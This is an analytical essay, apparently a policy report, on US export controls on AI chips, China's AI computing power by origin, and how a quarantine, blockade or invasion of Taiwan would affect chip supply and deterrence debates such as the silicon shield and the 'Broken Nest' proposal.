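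The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 Nvidia processors in Virginia without triggering the new licence requirement, while renting them in Malaysia would trigger it. This difference makes some sense if American officials can watch domestic operators more closely, but the rule doesn't require those operators to check their customers.

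A separate provision aimed at smuggling now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. If this rule had been in force earlier, a company like Megaspeed would have needed licences for its imports to Malaysia.

### First effects on Chinese developers

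Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its planned data centres abroad. Bankers were reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, a source told the Wall Street Journal.

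Delays to particular models are harder to attribute to the rule. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had fallen behind with GLM-5.5, which it had expected to release in November. One source said the restrictions could push the release into 2027. But the rule took effect only on 19 November, and existing rental services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so something else probably caused the initial delay. A source familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

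Chinese developers were short of processors well before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing a model in July and apologised for usage limits in October. DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November, reportedly to free computing power for training.

Developers that have already adapted their software to Huawei's chips are less exposed. DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's Ascend chips for its next flagship model, V5, after an earlier attempt to train on them failed. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips overseas. Even if V5 succeeds, Huawei would have to supply many more processors to replace those Nvidia chips. One of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has many of Huawei's newest chips but only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre.

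### China's AI computing power by origin

ChinaTalk counts about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from chips acquired by the end of 2025. It classifies all Chinese-designed processors as "homegrown", including those with TSMC dies. The last two rows of the table divide these processors by where their dies were made.

| Origin | H100-equivalents | Range | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Early A100 sales |
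| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) or 660,000 (Epoch AI) | 194,000–1.6 million | Share of smuggling detected |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Undisclosed customers |
| Chinese designs made at TSMC or Samsung | About 575,000 | 350,000–800,000 | Division between foundries |
| Chinese designs made in China | About 325,000 | 100,000–550,000 | Division between foundries |

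Huawei's processors account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the last two rows. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 single-die 910Bs and 650,000 two-die 910Cs, which together contain 1.9 million dies. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging, Huawei used about 2.3 million dies to make them all. Huawei received 2 to 3 million TSMC dies through Sophgo, so TSMC could have made nearly all the dies it used.

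The upper figure for foreign foundries assumes that TSMC made all of Huawei's dies and that TSMC and Samsung made half of the other designers' chips, measured by computing power. The lower figure assumes that TSMC made half of Huawei's dies and that neither foundry made any of the other designers' chips. Samsung's share is probably small, since Baidu's Kunlun unit, reportedly a Samsung customer, accounts for only 25,800 H100-equivalents.

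With ChinaTalk's figures for the other rows, chips made by foreign foundries provided 80% to 96% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and nearly all of that came from chips made by TSMC. Excluding rented chips, the foreign share was 69% to 94%. China therefore relied on TSMC for most of its AI computing power even after Washington had closed most of the direct routes to these chips.

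The rental and smuggling entries are the least reliable, because people who know the numbers have reasons to keep them private. The entries for Chinese chips are uncertain because estimates of the 910C's performance differ. ChinaTalk rates it at 77% of an H100 on paper, while DeepSeek reportedly measured about 60% when running a model. Using 60% would lower the 910C total by 110,000 H100-equivalents.

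A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on demand, also reached a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that China's AI services and training needed at least 558,000, then assumed that the whole stock was only 20% utilised. Assuming 40% utilisation would halve the total to 1.4 million, so the match between the two analyses is weaker evidence than it seems.

Chinese factories' share has grown since then. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s, with roughly 550,000 of that coming from Ascend 950s, whose dies SMIC probably makes. Ignoring other purchases, adding the Ascend 950s and about 100,000 H200s to the table would raise the share made in China from 11% to about 23%. If the new rule then ended all foreign rentals, the share would rise to about 31%, but Chinese companies would have a quarter less computing power. Admitting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would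 replace more than half of the lost computing power and reduce the Chinese-made share to about 26%.

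## What a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would do to chip supply

Most of the Nvidia processors that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and those plants run on imported fuel. Taiwan produced only 5.3% of its own energy in 2025, down from 8.3% in 2016, according to UDN's *華府智庫示警：共軍鎖台 2028年風險最高*. Taiwan's chip plants also need imported chemicals, spare parts and machines. China could interrupt these shipments with a customs quarantine, a blockade or an invasion.

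### How long Taiwan's fuel would last

Taiwan's economics ministry reported in March 2026 that the island had enough gas for 11 days, coal for 40 and oil for 150. The table combines these figures with the results of two think-tank exercises.

| Time without imports | Fuel that runs out | Electricity left |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 days | Natural gas | About half |
| 6–9 weeks | Coal | About 20% |
| 20–26 weeks | Oil | About 16% |

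The first electricity figure comes from *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), a report on an exercise run by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The other two come from CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), which presents a baseline in which nothing reaches Taiwan.

TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. If supply fell to half its normal level, the government could keep the chip plants running by cutting off many other users. Fox News reports that FDD's exercise led to a choice between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers. If supply fell to 20%, TSMC would need half of the remaining electricity. CSIS concludes that all manufacturing would stop at that level, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

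Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Economic Affairs dismissed a warning from Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy. Having eleven days of gas does little to justify the ministry's confidence.

Chemicals and spare parts would probably last longer than gas. Foundries usually hold weeks or months of supplies, though some light-sensitive coatings spoil within months. A sudden power cut does faster damage because it can ruin wafers partway through production.

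### A customs quarantine

CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* describes an operation led by China's coast guard to show that China controls access to Taiwan, without sealing the island off. CSIS considers this more likely in the near term than a blockade or invasion. In its milder scenario, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules", requires ships to file declarations with Chinese authorities and concentrates on one main port. According to Taiwan News, nearly 30 warships keep foreign forces away, and China starts to scale back after about a week if most companies comply. The harsher scenario covers the whole island.

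If shipping companies comply with a quarantine at sea, TSMC loses little beyond some delayed deliveries. Finished chips are light and valuable, so most leave by air, and the quarantine does not stop flights.

TSMC would be in much more trouble if China let container ships through but blocked fuel. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, whose analysis UDN summarises, describes a quarantine in which the coast guard stops oil and gas tankers and Beijing calls this domestic law enforcement. Electricity would become scarce within two weeks, even though chemicals and spare parts kept arriving.

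A quarantine would at first spare China's own chip supply. The Maritime Executive's *China's Opening Salvo Against Taiwan Will Likely Be a Partial Blockade* predicts little or no disruption to Chinese trade. But if a gas shortage cut power to TSMC's factories and stopped production, Xiaomi would lose its supply of phone processors along with Apple.

Beijing may also be unable to keep the operation limited. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) explains how insurance could turn inspections into a blockade. If 1% of ships in a war zone are lost, owners pay 3% to 4% of a ship's value to insure the hull. Commercial insurance breaks down once losses reach the upper single digits, and many policies end automatically if major powers start fighting. *Asymmetric Spending* (Hanacek and Richards) cites the Strait of Hormuz, where selective strikes, harassment and uncertain insurance disrupted traffic without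 a full closure.

### A blockade

A blockade would probably stop outbound flights first. In a Bloomberg Economics scenario republished by Insurance Journal (2026), Chinese patrols require aircraft to disclose their cargo or land in China for inspection. Few airlines would keep flying, so customers would stop receiving TSMC's chips while its plants still had fuel. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories elsewhere to run out within weeks. ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* cites five days of inventory for American companies, but that figure dates from the pandemic shortage, when stocks were unusually low.

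In the most detailed public study of what would happen next, Cancian and two colleagues ran 26 war games for CSIS. They set the games in 2028 and simulated up to 20 weeks. China's options ranged from boarding merchant ships to missile attacks on Taiwan and American bases, while Taiwan and the United States could do as little as keep the Taiwanese navy in nearby waters or as much as launch American strikes on the Chinese mainland. The researchers fixed both sides' level of force in 21 games and let the players choose it in the other five. For each week, the researchers calculated how many ships got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate from the cargo.

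In war games without American forces, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan, even when the United States supplied munitions. In one game with American escorts and fighting confined to the sea, electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level before convoys restored it, with the loss of more than 100 merchant ships. In the worst game that Defense News describes, Taiwan could meet only 24% of its electricity demand, and the United States and Taiwan lost 153 merchant ships and 33 warships.

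Chip production would suffer even in the game in which the convoys succeeded. With Taiwan's electricity supply at 35% of normal, TSMC would need more than a quarter of what remained, and hospitals, water pumps and the military would have stronger claims to it. The plants would probably have to shut down for several weeks.

Bombing the grid would make convoys much less useful. Under the games' rules, each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of generating capacity and Taiwan can restore 1,738 megawatts a week, so China would need to drop only about 212 tons a week to cancel out the repairs. In one variant, Taiwan hardens the grid and doubles its repair capacity, which would raise the figure to about 850 tons.

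These numbers depend on weapons that neither side has used in a war of this intensity. The fuel stocks are better evidence, and they suggest that TSMC could not operate normally for more than a few weeks without resupply. Webster proposes building 2 gigawatts of diesel generation in northern Taiwan, which would keep hospitals, telecoms and emergency services running for about five months but leave little power for chip plants.

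Idle plants could take months to restart exports after shipping resumed, according to Bloomberg Economics. Engineers would have to clean and recalibrate machines before starting new wafers, which would then take months to process.

### An invasion

In an invasion, TSMC could lose its staff and electricity on the first day, however much fuel Taiwan had stored. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China opens with missile strikes and cyberattacks, cuts undersea cables and blockades the island. Many military targets are close to economic centres, so missiles could damage chip plants that China wanted to keep. Even at an undamaged plant, engineers might be unwilling to work during a siege.

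If China won, it would need foreign companies' cooperation to keep TSMC's plants running. bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* stresses that TSMC relies on constant work with foreign partners, including software support. Applied Materials and ASML would have to keep sending parts, Japanese companies would have to keep sending coatings, and Nvidia would have to trust a Chinese-controlled plant with its designs. These companies' governments could forbid all of this within days.

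The most advanced chipmaking machines might not work after an invasion. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* carries a Bloomberg report from May 2024, based on unnamed sources, that both companies have ways to disable the machines if China invades. When the Dutch government asked about the threat, ASML assured it that the machines could be disabled, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Neither company has publicly demonstrated the method, and it might fail if China cut the plant's connections first. Even then, output would not continue for long without technicians. Evertiq's *ASML* notes that EUV machines need large numbers of them and would stop without them.

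### What China could still gain

China is most likely to gain something if the plants and staff survive. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China disrupts traffic around Taiwan until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, then offers to buy 51% of the company and protect its ships and flights. TSMC's engineers would still be at work, and foreign governments would have to decide whether to cripple a working company that their own industries depended on. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Washington might extend its export controls to the island if China controlled the industry. TSMC's most advanced lines would then slowly run short of parts, but American customers would also lose their chips.

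After an invasion, China would have a better chance of running TSMC's older production lines than its newest ones. TSMC's original 7nm process does not need EUV machines, and Huawei may already have a chip layout that fits it, because TSMC made the 910B die at 7nm. At TSMC's defect rate, 20,000 wafers a month would supply dies for about 3.7 million two-die Ascend chips a year, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026. China would also have to find enough memory for the chips and keep the plant's staff and machines working, so a few months of production is more plausible than a few years.

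China could also move captured equipment. If an advanced factory needs 15 immersion DUV machines for every 20,000 wafers a month, 50 machines could support about 67,000 wafers a month, more than three times China's current 7nm-class capacity. Chinese technicians have experience repairing these machines and could strip some for parts.

The EUV machines would be valuable to China even if they never ran again. The Shenzhen team's main weakness was its mirrors, and a command that disables a machine does not necessarily destroy the mirrors inside it. Some of TSMC's engineers also know how to use EUV in volume production, which nobody at SMIC has done. The machines and the engineers could each save China years of development.

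*Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how Taiwan could try to keep China from using its chip plants after an invasion, by destroying them, sabotaging them or evacuating essential staff. Evacuation would deny China the engineers' knowledge but leave the machines behind. Over several years, China could plausibly gain a larger 7nm industry and a faster EUV programme from an invasion, but not a steady supply of 2nm and 3nm chips.

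### What the world economy would lose

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year. Its 2024 estimate, reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, was $10 trillion. The table shows the newer estimates of lost gross domestic product (GDP).

| Economy | War, first year | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
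| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| Taiwan | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% |

The model adds up the effects of lost chips, lost trade and financial panic. It assumes that factories cut output in proportion to the chips they lose, because a car or phone with one chip missing can't be sold. In the blockade case, output of advanced electronics falls by 60%, output of cars and home electronics falls by 30%, and China and the United States impose 50% tariffs on each other. In the war case, the two countries stop trading altogether, fighting disrupts ports across East Asia, and South Korea's GDP falls by 23%.

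China's loss in a blockade is close to its loss in a war. One reason is that, in the war case, China keeps its own chips at home, which limits the shortfall for its factories to 30%. That figure looks too low, because China makes plenty of mature chips but they can't replace the 3nm processor in a phone.

The 12.5% estimate for Taiwan is harder to believe. In CSIS's baseline, a total blockade ends manufacturing in Taiwan after about two months, so a year-long blockade would shrink the economy by far more than that. Bloomberg Economics itself expects a real blockade to end much sooner, which would reduce all the losses in the right-hand column.

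Other assumptions could make the estimates too low. The model leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and may understate a crash in AI shares. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15% of GDP in the war case.

The Rhodium Group estimates that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. That figure measures exposed business rather than GDP. Industries that use chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. China's own shipping is also exposed, because nearly $1.3 trillion of its trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024.

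### Which Chinese industries would stop

Chinese customs recorded about $386 billion of chip imports in 2024. Roughly a third of China's chip imports in recent years came from Taiwan, which implies about $130 billion in 2024. That is more than ten times the roughly $10 billion that customers in mainland China paid TSMC that year.

The customs figure is much higher because it includes processors that Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek buy from TSMC and send to Chinese assembly plants, as well as memory and mature chips from other Taiwanese companies. Many of these chips leave China inside phones and computers. A stoppage would therefore hit Chinese factories that do not buy directly from TSMC.

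Phone makers would suffer first. TSMC makes most of the chips that Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Bloomberg's analysts think global smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% once shops had sold their stock, and that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales. Many of the jobs lost would be in Chinese assembly plants. Huawei would do better than the others because SMIC makes its phone processors.

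Computer production would fall less, since Intel has over 70% of the market for PC processors and makes many of its own chips. Carmakers could replace many of the chips they need at 28nm and above, and those in China could get them largely from domestic foundries. They would have more trouble replacing the 5nm processors used for driver assistance, so Chinese factories might keep building cars without some functions.

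China's AI companies could keep using the processors they already own or rent, but they would get few new ones from Nvidia, legally or illegally.

### New AI computing power after a stoppage

A simple calculation shows how much new AI computing power each side could still produce in a year if Taiwan's output ended:

computing power = wafers × good dies per wafer / dies per processor × share surviving packaging × H100s per processor

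For China, assume that SMIC makes 20,000 7nm-class wafers a month and uses half of them for Huawei's Ascend 950. Each wafer has 50 good dies, each processor needs two, and 75% survive packaging. One Ascend 950 has about half the peak 8-bit speed of an H100. That gives

120,000 × 50 / 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents

The United States and its allies would still have TSMC's first Arizona plant, which the company originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month. If all of those wafers carried Blackwell-sized dies, with 29 good dies per wafer, the plant could supply about 3.5 million two-die processors a year, each equal to about 2.3 H100s.

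Arizona's dies would then need packaging, and TSMC's CoWoS lines are in Taiwan. Those lines could package about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. If companies elsewhere could package 5,000 a month in the first year and get 15 working processors from each wafer, they could finish 900,000 processors that year, about a quarter of what Arizona's dies would allow.

Samsung and Intel would add nothing in the first year, because Nvidia would need at least a year to redesign its chips for their processes. If they together contributed 25,000 wafers a month in a later year, with 13 good dies per wafer, that would be enough for another 2 million processors, but packaging would still limit the total. The table is based on an assumed packaging capacity of 15,000 wafers a month by then.

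| Case | Processors per year | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States and allies, first year | 0.9 million | 2.0 million |
| United States and allies, later year | 2.7 million | 6.1 million |
| China, SMIC at 20,000 wafers a month | 2.25 million | 1.1 million |
| China, SMIC at 50,000 | 5.6 million | 2.8 million |
| China, SMIC at 100,000 | 11.25 million | 5.6 million |

The packaging figures for the allies are the weakest assumptions here. Doubling the first-year capacity would double the result.

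By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia ships more than 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026, at least 25 times as many as Huawei. If chip production in Taiwan stopped, the supply of AI chips available to the United States and its allies would fall by about 90% in the first year, and their lead over China's factories would shrink to about two to one. If SMIC had already reached the 100,000 wafers a month that China's chipmakers are aiming for, it could make dies for almost three times as much computing power as the United States and its allies produced that year.

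A shortage of memory would probably prevent that. At CXMT's current yields, 11.25 million of the faster 950DT processors would take about 480,000 memory wafers a month, and CXMT can process only around 300,000 for all its products. Even 2.25 million processors would take nearly 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei could stretch the supply with the 950PR, which uses cheaper memory, but expanding SMIC would do little for AI unless CXMT also improved greatly. Bloomberg Economics assumes a 30% shortfall in output from China's factories in a war. If shortages of foreign coatings and machine parts also cut SMIC's output by that much, the figure of 1.1 million would fall to about 800,000.

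The allies' figures also depend on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a blockade confined to Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung could still ship it from Korea. In a wider war that closed Korean ports, fabs in Arizona would have processor dies but little HBM to package with them, since Micron supplies less than a fifth of the world's HBM and makes much of its memory in Taiwan.

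## Whether dependence on Taiwan makes war less likely

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost China 11% of its GDP in the first year, partly because Chinese factories would run short of chips. Many Taiwanese hope that such losses keep China from attacking. Some American analysts think the losses matter little to Beijing. Others worry that the United States now relies so heavily on TSMC that China has a reason to disable the company's plants.

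### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that chips protect Taiwan. *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) argued mainly from American self-interest. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of computer hardware, and an attack would have wiped trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. Addison therefore thought the United States would very probably defend the island, much as it had gone to war over Kuwait and its oil. As evidence, he cited the two aircraft carrier groups it sent in 1996, when China test-fired missiles in the Taiwan Strait before an election.

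The term "silicon shield" now usually refers to the idea that China will not attack Taiwan because doing so would destroy chips that China's own economy needs. Addison adopted this version in a 2009 documentary. He explains on SemiWiki that much of Taiwan's electronics production had moved to China by then, so an attack would have hurt China directly. In the Taipei Times (2009), he argues that disrupting the industry would be "self-destructive".

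Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in a 2021 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy* (2021), from Taiwan's Office of the President, summarises the essay as a case for Taiwan as a "force for good". Tsai called the chip industry a shield that lets Taiwan protect itself and others when authoritarian governments try to disrupt supply chains. Her claim is more modest than Addison's, since she didn't say that chips would prevent an invasion. Taipei Times (2021) reported her warning of "catastrophic consequences" if Taiwan fell, which she based on democracy and regional security.

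In 2022, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said an invasion would leave the company's plants "non-operable" and that TSMC's importance to China's economy was a deterrent (Taipei Times, 2022). An official at the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, guessed that China would have attacked "much earlier" without the chip industry (Daily Maverick, 2025). Taiwan's economics ministry has been more cautious, avoiding the word "shield" and saying only that Taiwan has an important position in the global supply chain (Taipei Times, 2022).

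The long peace is weak evidence for either version of the shield argument. *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) calls China's past restraint "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One of them was that China lacked the means to conquer the island quickly. China had also refrained from invading for decades before TSMC opened in 1987. Whether chip dependence deters China can be tested only once Beijing believes that it could win a war.

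A valuable industry could also attract an attacker. In Addison's film, Chih-Yuan Lu, the president of the Taiwanese chipmaker Macronix, compared the industry to jade in the pocket of someone who can't defend himself. But TSMC's plants would be very hard to run after an invasion, and Defense Priorities, an American think tank, calls them a weak incentive to invade.

### American factories and American protection

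If Addison's original argument is right, TSMC's plants in Arizona should weaken Taiwan's protection. The American congressman Seth Moulton argued that the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, could lead China to conclude that Washington "is not going to bother to defend Taiwan" once it no longer needs the island's chips (FTV News, 2023). Many Taiwanese share this worry. Asia Times connects it to the Taiwanese government's decision in 2025 to reject an American proposal to split chip production evenly between the two countries.

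The usual answer is that American interest in Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry. Taipei Times (2025) dates that interest to 1945, which is a little too simple. In January 1950 President Truman said the United States would not intervene militarily, and he sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait only after the Korean War began that June. Still, the United States reversed its position for strategic reasons, before Taiwan had a chip industry.

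More chip factories outside Taiwan could make the United States readier to resist China. Picarsic (2025) wants American industry to diversify so that Taiwan is no longer a "single point of failure". If China blockaded the island, an American president with other sources of chips would be under less pressure to accept Beijing's terms. But the president might also see less reason to fight, because losing Taiwan's chips would do the United States less harm.

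It is too early to tell from chip production in Arizona which effect is stronger, because most advanced chips are still made in Taiwan. Moulton's argument would look much more convincing if American arms deliveries or war planning for Taiwan shrank as Arizona's share of production grew, with no other obvious cause.

### "Broken Nest"

McKinney and Harris would make the threat to China's chip supply explicit. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) distinguishes between deterrence by denial, which threatens an attacker with failure, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make success too costly. They think denial no longer works well because China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aims to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expects the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond.

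McKinney and Harris propose a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" as an alternative. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants, perhaps through an automatic mechanism that starts once officials confirm an invasion. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers and offer them refuge. Taiwan could also publicise plans to hit Chinese chip plants with missiles, including SMIC's in Shanghai. They cite a report that China produced only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, and conclude that its high-tech industries would stop in the middle of a war.

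McKinney and Harris don't expect this to work alone, so their plan also includes sanctions, preparation for guerrilla warfare and a signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia could build nuclear weapons. Washington would also reassure Beijing that it does not support formal independence for Taiwan, so that China would find it easier to accept continued peace. They admit that the plan would mean accepting that China might conquer Taiwan, and destroying Taiwanese infrastructure at great cost, but argue that a war between the United States and China would be far worse for the Taiwanese.

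Some Americans support destroying the plants mainly to keep China from capturing them. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, compared destroying them to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940. Elbridge Colby has said the decision should not be left to Taiwan, according to *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* in Tom's Hardware. Moulton became notorious in Taiwan for a similar remark, but Liberty Times points out that he offered the idea as an example and did not call it the best strategy.

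Taiwanese officials reject the idea of destroying TSMC's facilities. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility (Taiwan News). Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said destroying TSMC's facilities was unnecessary because the company could not operate without foreign suppliers, even if China owned it (Taiwan News). Hioe (2023) argues that American advocates of the idea ignore Taiwan's agency, since an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war, and that such talk feeds Chinese disinformation.

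The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes much the same case from Washington. It notes that Chinese state media had already publicised an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and favours a chip embargo instead.

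Chen's objection can be put in numbers. Let L be China's loss if TSMC's plants stop, q₀ the probability that Beijing already gives to a stoppage in an invasion, and q₁ the probability once it believes the threat. Then

added expected loss = (q₁ − q₀) × L

If Beijing already sees a 90% chance that the plants would be lost in a war, even a completely credible threat to destroy them raises that chance by only 10 percentage points. If Beijing puts the chance at 50%, the threat raises it by 50 points. The threat would also deny China the machines and older production lines that it might otherwise salvage. Because the threat matters more if Beijing expects to keep the plants, Chinese war plans that counted on using them would be strong evidence for the argument in "Broken Nest", but no such plans are public.

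The credibility of the threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants is a bigger problem, because the Taiwanese who would have to carry it out have publicly rejected it. An automatic trigger would solve this but create a risk of destroying the plants by accident. It would also do nothing about a blockade, which China could start without landing troops.

McKinney and Harris point to Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron ore mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. But Sweden kept selling ore to Germany for most of the war, so Germany had a supply to lose. A Taiwanese threat to destroy its chip plants would likewise deter China only if China were still getting chips from Taiwan.

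### Keeping China dependent on TSMC

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued since 2020 that cutting China off from TSMC weakens Taiwan's protection. In *Chips and China* (October 2022), he wrote that China had good reason to preserve TSMC while it needed the company's best chips, and asked what use TSMC would be to China if it couldn't get them. Taipei Times (2022) carried a similar warning that cutting China off completely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading". It also quotes a speech in which Tsai called both powers' dependence on Taiwanese chips "not a risk".

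In February 2025 Thompson set out a full proposal in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He argues that the United States should let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best processors. He also wants it to close the loopholes in its ban on chipmaking equipment, so that SMIC can't replace what TSMC sells. He accepts that this would help Chinese AI and might encourage China to develop its own chipmaking equipment, but thinks these drawbacks are justified because China would lose more by attacking Taiwan.

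Thompson underestimated China's dependence when he wrote that SMIC made Huawei's Ascend processors. TSMC had probably made most of the dies in the ones then on sale. Much of the dependence he wants to restore still exists. Most of the Taiwanese chips that China imports don't come from direct orders at TSMC, so the November 2026 rule has removed only a small part of what China would lose in a war.

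Beijing may not want to depend on TSMC again. Thompson expects Huawei to choose better chips if it can get them, and Chinese companies did want Nvidia's H200. But after Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing held back most of the imports. The Chinese government seems willing to accept weaker chips for a while to avoid relying on a supply that Washington can cut off. Thompson's plan would fail if TSMC were reopened to Chinese designers and Beijing still told them to use SMIC. Large orders to TSMC that continued for years would support his view, and the United States could test this by allowing orders for phone chips before AI processors.

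Taiwan might also use China's remaining purchases as leverage. Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who doesn't believe in the silicon shield, suggests in *TSMC: Taiwan's Silicon Dagger* (2022) that Taiwan quietly delay chip shipments, or the expansion of TSMC's Nanjing plant, when China sends ships and aircraft to harass it. By his figure, Chinese customers then accounted for about 20% of TSMC's sales, but their share had fallen to 6% by the second quarter of 2026. American rules already forbid TSMC to sell some chips to China, so Taiwan can't threaten to withhold those.

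### The view that Beijing gives chips little weight

All these proposals assume that chips could change Beijing's decision. The Council on Foreign Relations article questions this, arguing that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if the island were poor and agrarian. Chan argues that Xi Jinping has accepted high economic costs to strengthen the Party's control, and that the Party could survive without a thriving high-tech industry.

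Roger Cliff, a China specialist at the US Army War College, explains in *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the article, why outsiders can't simply add up the losses from a war (Cliff 2022). He says that China already has most of the material benefits of unification through trade, travel and investment. The remaining benefits are largely symbolic, and a leader who achieved unification would become a national hero. But the Party's legitimacy also depends on rising living standards. Cliff thinks Chinese leaders would accept almost any loss if Taiwan seemed about to be lost permanently.

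Cliff also agrees with Chan that chips would be a small part of what China would lose in a war. China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, over four times the value of its chip imports from Taiwan. This comparison understates the importance of chips, since a factory may be unable to finish a $500 phone without a $50 processor. Still, a government willing to lose its main export markets is unlikely to be deterred by losing access to TSMC.

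McKinney and Harris reply that Beijing has long balanced Taiwan against other goals. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that unification could wait a hundred years and that he would not want the island even if it were offered to him then. Mao's patience shows that a leader can want Taiwan and still weigh the consequences of taking it, but China had no realistic way of taking the island in 1975.

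Several of China's military exercises give the fourth view some support, because they followed political events rather than changes in chip supply. The large exercise of August 2022 followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and began two months before the October chip controls. Others followed Tsai's meeting with Pelosi's successor in April 2023 and President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May 2024. But an exercise carries far less risk than a war, so these cases are better evidence of what provokes Beijing than of what keeps it from attacking.

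Both sides could be partly right. The prospect of losing chips gives Beijing one more reason to wait in an ordinary year, but it would probably count for little in a crisis over Taiwan's independence. Evidence that Chinese leaders had postponed an attack because of chip supplies would disprove the fourth view, and a decision to attack without regard to those supplies would confirm it.

### A motive to stop production in Taiwan

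Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports denying China advanced chips. In January 2026 he compared selling them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that the cases differ because Chinese missiles could destroy the factories on which American AI depends, even without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argues, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

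He also argues that China has been able to wait because its military and industrial position has improved each year. Waiting would become dangerous for China if AI made the United States much stronger each year and China could not get the chips to keep up. American customers now spend almost 13 times as much at TSMC as Chinese customers do, so the United States would lose far more of its chip supply in a war than China would. Ng (2025), in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, warns of the same imbalance and adds that China would gain great influence if its factories supplied a large share of the world's remaining chips.

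In the strongest form of the argument, China could stop chip production without openly attacking TSMC. It could sabotage the power grid or obstruct fuel shipments and deny that this was its aim. China would also not need to get any chips itself, as long as the American lead stopped growing.

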